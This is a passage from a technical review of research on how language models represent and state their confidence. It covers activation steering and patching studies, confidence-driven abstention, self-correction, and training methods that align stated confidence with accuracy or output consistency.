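Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one position and layer. To find numbers that represent confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in correctness. The difference between their average activations gives a direction v, and steering changes the activations r to

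r + α × v,

where α sets the strength. Adding v at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects were largest at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break did nothing, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the activations.

Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a rating. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input for every answer token with an average from other questions, which left the model unable to tell what it had answered. On 200 questions that it had originally rated with high confidence, its confidence fell to the lowest class. The researchers then put the original activations back at a single position and layer and measured

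recovery = (patched confidence − corrupted confidence) / (original confidence − corrupted confidence).

At layer 25, restoring the activations at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a recovery of 24.3% would raise it to 0.24. Restoring the activations at the final colon in the late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, as it must, because the reply comes directly from those activations.

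Noising, the reverse test, removes information from an otherwise intact prompt. The researchers replaced the activations at the line break with their average over 100 other questions, half with high confidence and half with low. This partially disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. Noising the token after the line break had no effect.

The line break could also influence the rating because it carries the content of the answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues moved its activations from one question to another. Suppose the model is almost certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the researchers insert the line-break activations from a question it rated "Really unlikely". The text still contains the same question and answer, but the stated confidence falls. Activations from a high-confidence question raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. Ratings changed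 less when the two questions had similar confidence, so inserting activations from another question doesn't fully explain the effect.

The swaps are good evidence that the line break carries information that determines the rating, but they don't establish what that information is. A question that the model rates "Really unlikely" probably also has a more obscure subject, and a swap would move information about the subject to the other question along with everything else.

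### How the information reaches the rating

Kumaran and colleagues traced where the rating comes from by blocking attention, which prevents one token from drawing on another. About 10% of the ratings changed when they stopped the final colon from attending to the question and the answer, the same share as when they blocked its attention to the irrelevant token after the line break. So the model doesn't seem to compute the rating by attending from the colon back to the answer.

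Blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect at first either, but information could still reach the colon through the more than one hundred tokens between them. With a much shorter prompt that requested a digit from 0 to 9, blocking this connection changed up to 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

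Kumaran and colleagues conclude that these results rule out just-in-time computation, but the results rule it out only at the colon. In the longer prompt, preventing all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. Allowing only the line break to attend to it reduced this to 40%. The line break therefore passes on much of the information, but the rating also depends on information that other tokens, all of them in the request, get from the answer. Some of the evaluation could take place at those tokens. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route but not the only one.

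### The position that produces the answer

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, patching and noising at the colon just before the answer, and none of the three affected stated confidence. The activations at that colon determine the probabilities for the first answer token, so changing them should have changed the confidence if it were a readout of the answer's token probabilities.

This is weaker evidence against a first-order account than it appears. The position before the answer holds the model's prediction for the first token only, and the probabilities of later tokens are computed at the answer tokens. A prediction becomes a measure of ease only when the model combines it with the token that follows. In the patching experiment, the answer tokens were still corrupted, so the model couldn't have used the restored prediction to work out how likely its answer had been. Noising is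 a better test, because it removed the prediction and left the answer intact. But it did so one layer at a time, and the other layers may have preserved the information.

### How much token probabilities explain

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in stated confidence the answer's token probabilities can explain. They computed six measures from the log-probabilities of the answer tokens and used them to predict the model's ratings with linear regression. They then added the activations at the line break to the same regression. All the percentages below are for questions they hadn't used to fit the regression.

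| Predictor | Variance in stated confidence explained |
|---|---|
| Lowest log-probability of any token | 10.1% |
| Average over the tokens | 8.4% |
| First token | 7.0% |
| Variance across the tokens | 5.1% |
| Last token | 3.9% |
| Highest log-probability of any token | 2.5% |
| All six together | 10.0% |
| Line-break activations, in addition to all six | 38% |

The six measures together explain 10% of the variance in stated confidence, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. They do slightly worse than the best single measure because predictors that add no information can make predictions for new questions worse.

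Elsewhere the paper gives an R² of about 0.75 for the same line-break activations, meaning that they explain 75% of the variance on their own. The 38% is only what they add to the six measures. The regressions also differ in their penalty, a setting that keeps the weights small to limit the fitting of noise. For the 38%, Kumaran and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1, which is weak for a regression with thousands of inputs. For the 75%, they chose the penalty by how well it worked, although for the position before the answer. In the same comparison with the six measures, the activations in the second regression would have added about 65%, even if they also contained everything in those measures. The 38% is therefore probably an underestimate.

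The comparison is still uneven because Gemma has 5,376 activations at each position, which give the regression far more to work with than six numbers. Testing on new questions guards against fitting noise, but the regression could still use any property of the question or answer that correlates with the rating. If the model always gave lower ratings to questions about medieval law, for example, the regression could detect the subject and predict the ratings without finding any evaluation of the answer. The activations at the position before the answer provide a partial check, because the model has processed the whole question by then. They explained only about 20% of the variance, so most of the information seems to depend on the answer.

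The six measures also omit other wordings of the same answer, such as "Picasso" when the model wrote "Pablo Picasso". If a model's confidence followed the total probability of all the wordings, it would not closely match any of the six measures. The result is therefore evidence against a simple readout of the chosen tokens' probabilities, but it doesn't rule out a signal based on how strongly the model favors one meaning over others, which would also count as ease.

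Stated confidence also isn't more accurate than the token probabilities, even though it draws on more information. The average log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The evaluation behind stated confidence either adds too much information unrelated to correctness or leaves out too much relevant information.

### Other models and a reasoning trace

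The main results held when Gemma stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They also held for Qwen2.5-7B, although steering had a weaker effect on it. In both models, the line break influenced the ratings at earlier layers than the final colon did.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Magistral Small, an open reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. The prompt for the confidence rating included the model's whole reasoning trace. When they corrupted the question, the trace and the answer, restoring the activations at the line break again recovered much of the confidence. Swapping activations also changed the ratings, but mainly by raising low ones, perhaps because about 92% of the model's ratings were "Almost certain".

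Noising the line break, however, had no effect in Magistral. Its activations predicted the rating better as the trace went on, and at the last token of the trace they predicted it about as well as at the line break. If the same information is available in several places, removing it from one makes no difference. This fits the finding that edits to a trace change stated confidence, and means the token after the answer matters less in a model that reasons first.

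These results cover only open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Whether confidence guides the decision to answer

A confidence signal inside a model could influence what the model does as well as what it reports. An overlapping team at Google DeepMind tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer. They gave 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model first had to choose one of four options, then rated its confidence in that choice in a separate request. Later, the team asked the same question with a fifth option for not answering.

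GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When a fifth option let it decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers predicted these decisions from the probability of the option GPT-4o originally chose, after correcting it with a higher temperature. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when this probability was about 77%, and a rise of 10 percentage points made it about 12 points less likely to decline. The question's difficulty, its wording and whether Wikipedia had relevant information had much smaller effects. The option probability still accounted for only part of the model's decisions.

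Stated confidence improved predictions of whether the model would decline to answer for all four models, even though it separated right from wrong answers less well than the option probability did. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. This evidence is useful because it extends to larger models and a closed one, and because the models gave their ratings before they saw the option to decline. If stated confidence were just a conventional phrase, it would be unlikely to predict a later decision. But the ratings and the decisions could both depend on some feature of the questions that the researchers didn't control for.

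Steering provided more direct evidence. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from the fifth option to the real answers.

The steering direction makes this result hard to interpret. The researchers constructed it by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions where that preference was slight. The direction could therefore represent a tendency to answer, in which case steering along it would make the model answer more often even if confidence played no part. Their measure of the shift in confidence has the same problem because it includes the probability of the fifth option, declining to answer. A direction derived from the models'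 separate confidence ratings would have tested the claim better.

In the last experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o instead declined half of the time when the threshold was only 46%. DeepSeek gave its confidence about the right weight (1.05 in place of 1.80), while Gemma gave it too little (0.66). Gemma also ignored the original instruction almost completely, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Models can use their confidence to follow such a rule, but how they use it depends on the model and the prompt.

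The study also found that, in Gemma, activations at the position before the answer explained 39% of the variance in the confidence ratings, about twice as much as in the trivia experiments. The question format may explain the difference. When the options are in the text, the model can evaluate them before it chooses, but in an open question it has no written answer to evaluate until it produces one.

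Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models can strategically use knowledge of their own states. He didn't rely on self-reports, following research on animals, which can't describe their confidence. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong signs that they could assess and use their confidence in answering a question correctly, and that they could anticipate their own answers. Their token probabilities also suggested an internal signal that could support these abilities. But the abilities were coarse, appeared only in some contexts and seemed to differ in kind from those of people. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of this research, leaves open whether models really assess themselves or only reproduce memorized patterns.

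### Noticing and correcting errors

A second-order evaluation should help a model notice its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name but still recognize that the name they came up with is wrong.

Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, rated its confidence, judged in a new prompt whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. The improvement can't come from random sampling, because the model always chose the most likely token. It may not come from a separate evaluation either, because the second attempt followed different text, and Kim and Kang's results show that preceding text strongly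 affects an answer's probability.

Stated confidence predicted the model's verdicts much better than token probabilities did. Among wrong answers, it separated those the model rejected from those it accepted with an AUROC of 0.74, while the log-probability was no better than chance, at 0.48. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out a first-order account. But the comparison favors stated confidence, because "How likely is this answer to be correct?" and "Is this answer correct?" are nearly the same question, and the two replies could agree because both reflect the same bias. The log-probability result is more informative, because under a first-order account the model should reject the answers to which it had assigned the lowest probabilities.

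As in the earlier experiments, the token after the answer already contained much of the information. A probe, a simple model trained to predict something from activations, separated rejected from accepted wrong answers with an AUROC of at least 0.89, using activations from before the prompt asked for a verdict. These activations predict whether the model will call an answer wrong, not whether the answer is wrong. Gemma accepted most of its wrong answers, so even a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would miss most of its errors.

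Corrupting the answer tokens almost eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the token after the answer brought back about 74% of that ability, and restoring them at the last answer token brought back all of it. Removing the information at the token after the answer had no effect by itself, but removing it at both positions did more damage than removing it at the last answer token alone. The two positions seem to carry overlapping evaluations of the answer, so the model doesn't store its confidence only at one of them.

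Whether the model could correct an error was harder to predict. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Across 856 changed answers, stated confidence predicted which new answers were right with an AUROC of 0.52, and the probe did so with 0.61. Kumaran and colleagues describe the probe as picking up information about correctability that never appears in the model's output. The signal is weak in Gemma's trivia answers, but the probe's AUROC was 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.86 for Gemma when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

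### Accuracy information that the stated number leaves out

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares the activations that predict a model's actual accuracy with those that predict its stated confidence, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models rated their chance of solving a problem before attempting it, so the ratings are more like a student's prediction of later recall than confidence in a finished answer.

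Miao and Ungar measured accuracy by having each model answer every question 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe of the model's activations explained 55% of the variance in accuracy, and another explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. Each probe assigns a weight to every activation, and these weights define a direction. The cosine similarity of the two directions was below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that it has an internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong but fails to report this.

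Two signals can be related even if their directions are at right angles. Suppose two activations both rise whenever a question is easy. If one probe used only the first and the other only the second, their cosine similarity would be 0, yet their predictions would always agree. Miao and Ungar note a related problem, that many different probes can predict the same thing. They also compared sets of ten directions and found that the angles between them were close to those between random sets, but the same objection applies to this comparison.

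The prompt also seemed to affect how the two signals relate. When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the effort of solving a problem inflates the model's confidence.

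Their prompt doesn't fit this explanation. It tells the model to state its confidence and then solve the problem, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. No reasoning had taken place by then, so something about the instruction to solve the problem must have changed the directions. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that models state their confidence more accurately after reasoning.

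Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, the probe predicted the model's accuracy, and they steered the model's activations just enough to make it state a confidence close to that prediction. The steering direction came from prompts that told the model to be more or less confident. Steering along this direction could move Mistral's average confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. The table shows the calibration errors on those problems.

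| Model | Original stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement comes from the probe, which was trained on questions where the model's accuracy was known. Steering only makes the model repeat the probe's estimate, which a developer could show users directly. Miao and Ungar compare the steered ratings with uncorrected ones, so recalibrating the original ratings with the same labelled questions might achieve part of the gain more simply. The experiment shows that the activations contain information about accuracy before the model answers, but not whether the model could learn to use that information when it states its confidence.

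## Training models to state confidence that fits their knowledge

A model's activations can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Several research groups have tried to train models to report this information. Some groups reward a model when its reports match whether its answers are right, and others when its reports match an internal signal, such as token probability or output consistency.

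### Predicting accuracy before answering

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They used science and humanities questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems generated by a program, such as 48,213 × 87. The models answered without any reasoning, so the probabilities of the option letters fully described how they would answer.

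These probabilities give exact values for two quantities. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The formula for output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option is certain.

Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386. Consistency is therefore 1 − 0.168/1.386, or about 0.88, but accuracy is only 0.01.

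| Correct option | Other three options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to each model, along with a probe that turns the last layer's activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both to bring this number close to the original model's accuracy on each question. They kept about a tenth of the questions for testing, all from topics left out of training.

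On these topics, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 before training. But the earlier figure comes from percentages the model wrote and the later one from the probe, so part of the rise could come from reading the activations instead of asking the model. The researchers also used plain text prompts without the chat format that most of these models had learned, which may have made the written percentages worse.

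The adapters are used only for the prediction, and a model can't answer questions while they are active. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a network can learn about its own accuracy, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could state this knowledge alongside its answers.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

The correlation of 0.73 conceals two different patterns, which are easiest to see in one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B:

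| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although the researchers had trained the model to predict accuracy. The predictions were about right when the model strongly favored the correct option, but far too high on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong one.

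The model also never predicted an accuracy below 25% on these questions, which is the accuracy of guessing among four options. This floor makes sense if the predictions depend only on how concentrated the probabilities are. If options with probability p are correct in a share p of cases, the average accuracy for a given set of probabilities is the sum of their squares, which is never below 0.25 with four options. The sum is 0.94 in each of the first two rows of the earlier table, so a predictor based only on the spread of the probabilities, without information about which option is correct, would give 0.94 for both and be almost completely wrong on the second.

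On arithmetic, the predictions followed accuracy even where it differed from consistency, so they identified many of the mistakes that the model made consistently. The other models showed the same contrast. On the science, humanities and medical questions, the predictions' correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than their correlation with accuracy on average, and on arithmetic it was 0.27 lower.

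Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test covered multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training included harder multiplications as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. The medical test covered eye diseases, physiology and skin diseases, none of which were training topics. When the models trained on arithmetic were tested on the other subjects, their predictions switched to following consistency. Models trained on the other subjects followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic, so arithmetic questions don't produce the pattern by themselves.

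The researchers also measured how similar each test question was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar it was, the more the prediction tended to follow consistency, with a correlation of 0.49. But arithmetic makes up 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions, so the correlation may come largely from the contrast between arithmetic-trained models on arithmetic and every other combination of model and test questions.

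The models learned to follow consistency early in training. In the science, humanities and medical subjects, they later learned their accuracy on the individual training questions, but this didn't carry over to new topics. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, the overall correlation between its predictions and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictions still followed consistency, but on arithmetic they no longer followed accuracy more closely than consistency. The consistency signal is therefore present well before the layer that produces the option probabilities, so the probe isn't just reading the finished output.

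Yax and colleagues describe confidence that follows a model's consistency as a first-person form of self-knowledge, because the model draws on its own state, which is available for any question. They compare confidence that follows accuracy to the knowledge of an outside observer, who learns from a record of right and wrong answers which topics the model is good at. Such a record is little help on a topic it doesn't cover. A false belief that a model holds as firmly as a true one may produce the same internal state, so the model may have no way to detect the error from that state. Koriat's consensuality principle describes a similar situation in people, when most of them share a wrong answer and are confident in it.

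Another possible explanation for the arithmetic results is that the adapters learned some arithmetic from the 108,000 training questions, since the training targets reveal whether the option a model favors is right. The adapters could then recognize the original model's mistakes by working out the answers. That would also work only on similar questions, but the adapters would have become better at arithmetic without knowing the model any better.

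### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence itself, after reasoning and answering. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the stated confidence q:

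reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, but only 0.43 if it states 95%. When the stated confidence is calibrated, the average reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% avoids the penalty but earns exactly 0.

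Another common scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. With that rule, a calibrated report on an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, so the model would do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that rules with a bounded penalty can avoid this problem.

They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions with paragraphs of evidence. To test whether the improvement carries over, they averaged results across six other datasets.

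| Score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA calibration error | Other AUROC | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, reward with penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Answer-token probability, reward for correctness only | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

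The penalty barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA: training raised it from 39.7% to 62.1% with the penalty and to 63.0% without. Training on correctness alone made the stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence also became less informative after such training in Devic and colleagues' experiment.

On HotpotQA, the answer-token probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the trained reports did. The calibration error of these probabilities nearly equaled the share of wrong answers, so they must almost always have been close to 1, as in other models that reason before they answer. A fitted curve could still have turned the differences between them into usable probabilities on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, the trained reports did clearly better.

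On those datasets, the AUROC of the trained reports hardly changed, but their calibration error was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The training questions may be one reason. Each needed two paragraphs of evidence, and the researchers removed neither, one or both from equal shares of the questions. A model can learn from this to state low confidence when evidence is missing, but that doesn't help with trivia questions that come without any paragraphs.

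The stable AUROC is compatible with Yax and colleagues' finding that knowledge of accuracy doesn't extend far beyond the training data, because a model can separate right from wrong answers fairly well on unfamiliar questions by reporting how consistent its answers are. Damani and colleagues didn't test which signals the confidence reports followed.

*ConfTuner* also uses a form of the Brier score, but in fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Like Damani and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a separate estimate of the model's confidence as a target.

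### Matching token probability

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained models to state confidence that matches the probability of the option letter they chose, whether or not the answer was correct. They wanted users to at least get a consistent account of the model's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They took each model's response, including its answer and stated confidence, and made a preferred copy in which the token probability replaced the stated confidence. If a model had answered "B" with a stated confidence of 95% and a token probability of 0.82, the confidence in the preferred copy was 82%. No one had to mark the answers as right or wrong.

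The table gives average values for three models, tested on four datasets before and after training. The gap is the average distance between stated confidence and token probability, in percentage points.

| Model | Rank correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 → 0.42 | 10 → 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 → 0.13 | 23 → 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 → 0.23 | 39 → 44 |

Only Gemma improved. Its stated confidences and token probabilities were already mostly between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that training partly reinforced this tendency. Gemma's rank correlation also rose, which is evidence that it didn't only learn to state a high number every time. That alone would have shrunk the gap without making its reports more informative.

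Training moved Mistral's reports systematically away from their target. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset, the gap between stated confidence and token probability averaged 52 points after training, while the differences had a standard deviation of only 23 points. On average, then, the reports must have been either at least 47 points too high or at least 47 points too low.

The training method may be partly responsible. Direct preference optimization treats "82%" and "95%" as two pieces of text and doesn't account for how far apart they are. If the preferred number is usually the lower one, a model can learn to state low numbers in general, including numbers far below the target. A reward based on the distance between the stated number and the target would penalize this.

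Training also changed the answers, although the method replaced only the stated confidence. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 33% to 21%. Llama's accuracy rose on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues point out that the preferred responses included wrong answers, which may have lowered accuracy, but this doesn't explain Llama's improvement.

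Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the new confidence reports agreed with token probability, but not whether they predicted correct answers any better. They note that their method is most useful when token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence. It would therefore be a poor choice for reasoning models, whose final answers have token probabilities near 1 even when wrong.

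### Matching output consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to attach a confidence to every sentence of a response. The target confidence was the sentence's consistency with other responses the model gives to the same question.

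The models first learned the output format from examples, then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The main reward depended on how closely the stated confidences matched consistency. Smaller rewards for right answers, calibration against correctness and correct format were meant to preserve the models' other behavior. Because two of these smaller rewards depended on correctness, the training still needed labelled answers.

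The new element, metacognitive feedback, rewards a model for judging how well it has done this task. After each response, the model predicts the share of its sentences whose stated confidence matches their consistency to within a set tolerance. The quality of that prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If a response's confidences agree with consistency more than average, the program multiplies that part of its GRPO advantage by 1 + Z. An accurate self-assessment therefore strengthens the training signal from an above-average response, but it doesn't help a below-average one. Suppose three of four confidences match, so the actual share is 0.75, and this part of the advantage is 0.2. If the model predicted 0.75, Z is 1 and the advantage becomes 0.4. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the advantage becomes 0.35.

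The table shows results for two models on ten datasets. Agreement with consistency runs from 0 to 1. The Brier score here compares the model's consistency, which Liu and colleagues call its intrinsic confidence, with its accuracy, so a lower score means consistency better predicts whether an answer is correct.

| Model and training | Agreement | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
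| Llama-3.1-8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% figure is for Qwen3-8B, on which standard reinforcement learning did worse than no training. For Llama, the improvement was 9%, and the Brier score was worse than with standard reinforcement learning. They consider some trade-off unavoidable between matching confidence to the model's consistency and matching it to correctness, and they leave the balance to the developer.

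The agreement score refines one used in earlier studies, on which a model could get 0.75 by always sounding half certain. If the refined score has the same weakness, 0.83 is a more modest result than it looks. But Liu and colleagues also found that the trained models' stated confidence matched their consistency about equally well at every level, from low to high, whereas a model that always stated the same confidence would be right at one level and far off at the others.

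The improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on PopQA alone, both models scored at least 0.81 on each of the ten datasets, including mathematics and science. Training on mathematics problems or on questions without an answer gave similar averages. Yax and colleagues also found that a learned connection to consistency transfers to questions far from the training data.

In a second stage, another language model turned the numbers into hedges suited to the context, with almost no loss of agreement. By this measure, the trained 8-billion-parameter models did better than GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the researchers gave the larger models a prompt designed to improve their hedging. But the larger models answered 69% and 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for the trained Llama. A user can judge from hedges that match consistency how consistently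 the model gives an answer, but may still be better off with a more accurate model that hedges poorly.

### Combining consistency and correctness

Li, He and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of target in *From Sampling to Cognition*. They argue that the share of right answers in repeated samples is a poor measure of confidence, because it is 0 both for a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and for one that gives ten different wrong answers. The first model seems to hold a firm false belief, while the second is plainly guessing.

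Their target, CogConf, starts from the share of right answers, s, and adjusts it for how scattered the wrong ones are. The program samples ten answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy E of the groups that aren't correct, divided by log 10. The target is then

- 0.25 × (1 − a) × (1 − E) if no sample is right, where a is the share of samples that decline to answer
- s + 0.25 × (1 − s) × E if at least one sample is right.

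| Ten samples | Share right | CogConf |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 |
| All give different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Seven right, three with the same wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Seven right, three with different wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.74 |

CogConf depends mainly on the answer key, although Li and colleagues present it as a measure of the model's internal state. A pure consistency measure would give the first row the highest confidence, whereas CogConf never goes above 0.25 when every sample is wrong. This protects users from the worst errors of a consistency target, but the target then contains information the model may not have.

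The answer key also makes one test of CogConf uninformative. For Llama-3-8B, CogConf predicted whether the model's final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the share of sampled answers that were right, 0.65 for P(True) and 0.49 for the average token probability. Only the first two measures used the correct answer.

To train the models, Li and colleagues used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with the reward

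1 − 2 × |stated confidence − CogConf| + 0.25 if the answer is right.

Because this reward uses the absolute difference, it doesn't always favor calibrated reports. Suppose a model can't tell five questions apart, and CogConf is 1 for three of them and 0 for the other two. Stating 60% each time gives an average difference of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40, so the reward favors 100%. A squared difference, as in the Brier score, would favor 60%.

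Li and colleagues' training method, CogAlign, still produced good results. On TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, which supplied the training questions, calibration error fell from 0.265 to 0.075 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.273 to 0.078 for Mistral-7B. AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.642 for Llama and from 0.610 to 0.727 for Mistral, and accuracy hardly changed. Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that trains on correctness with a logarithmic scoring rule, did better on some tests. It had about half of CogAlign's calibration error for Llama on sports questions (0.075 against 0.140) and for Mistral on ARC-Challenge (0.032 against 0.062).

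Li and colleagues also compared questions that Llama always answered correctly with questions where all ten answers were wrong and widely scattered. Before training, the model's average confidence on a 10-point scale was 9.9 for the first group and 9.3 for the second. After training, the averages were 9.1 and 5.4. This is a large improvement, but 5.4 is still high for questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. The comparison left out questions to which Llama consistently gave the same wrong answer, and those errors are the hardest for a model to recognize.

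### What the choice of target changes

The five methods differ in what they train the report to match and in whether they need labelled answers:

| Method | What the report should match | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | Probability of the correct option | Needed |
| Damani and colleagues | Whether the answer is right | Needed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probability of the chosen option | Not needed |
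| Liu and colleagues | Consistency across samples | Needed for the secondary rewards |
| Li and colleagues | Share of right samples, adjusted for scattered errors | Needed |

The targets differ most when a model consistently makes the same mistake. If nine out of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the consistency target for that answer is 90% and the correctness target is 0%.

When a model is trained on a consistency target, adjusting its stated confidence afterwards to match graded answers can't fully correct such errors. If 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, the adjustment lowers the confidence for all of them to 80%, so the wrong answer about Australia still gets the same confidence as the right ones.

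Training a model on whether its answers were correct can teach it to recognize mistakes it makes consistently, but Yax and colleagues saw this only on questions similar to the training data. A company whose assistant answers questions about its products could collect answers marked right or wrong and train on them, but no set of marked answers covers everything users ask a general assistant.

Li and colleagues also trained versions of their models on the same questions with other targets, which allows a direct comparison. One version used only the share of samples that were correct, and another used only semantic entropy, which measures consistency without reference to the correct answer. The table gives averages over the four datasets not used in training.

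| Target | Llama-3-8B calibration error | Llama-3-8B AUROC | Mistral-7B calibration error | Mistral-7B AUROC |
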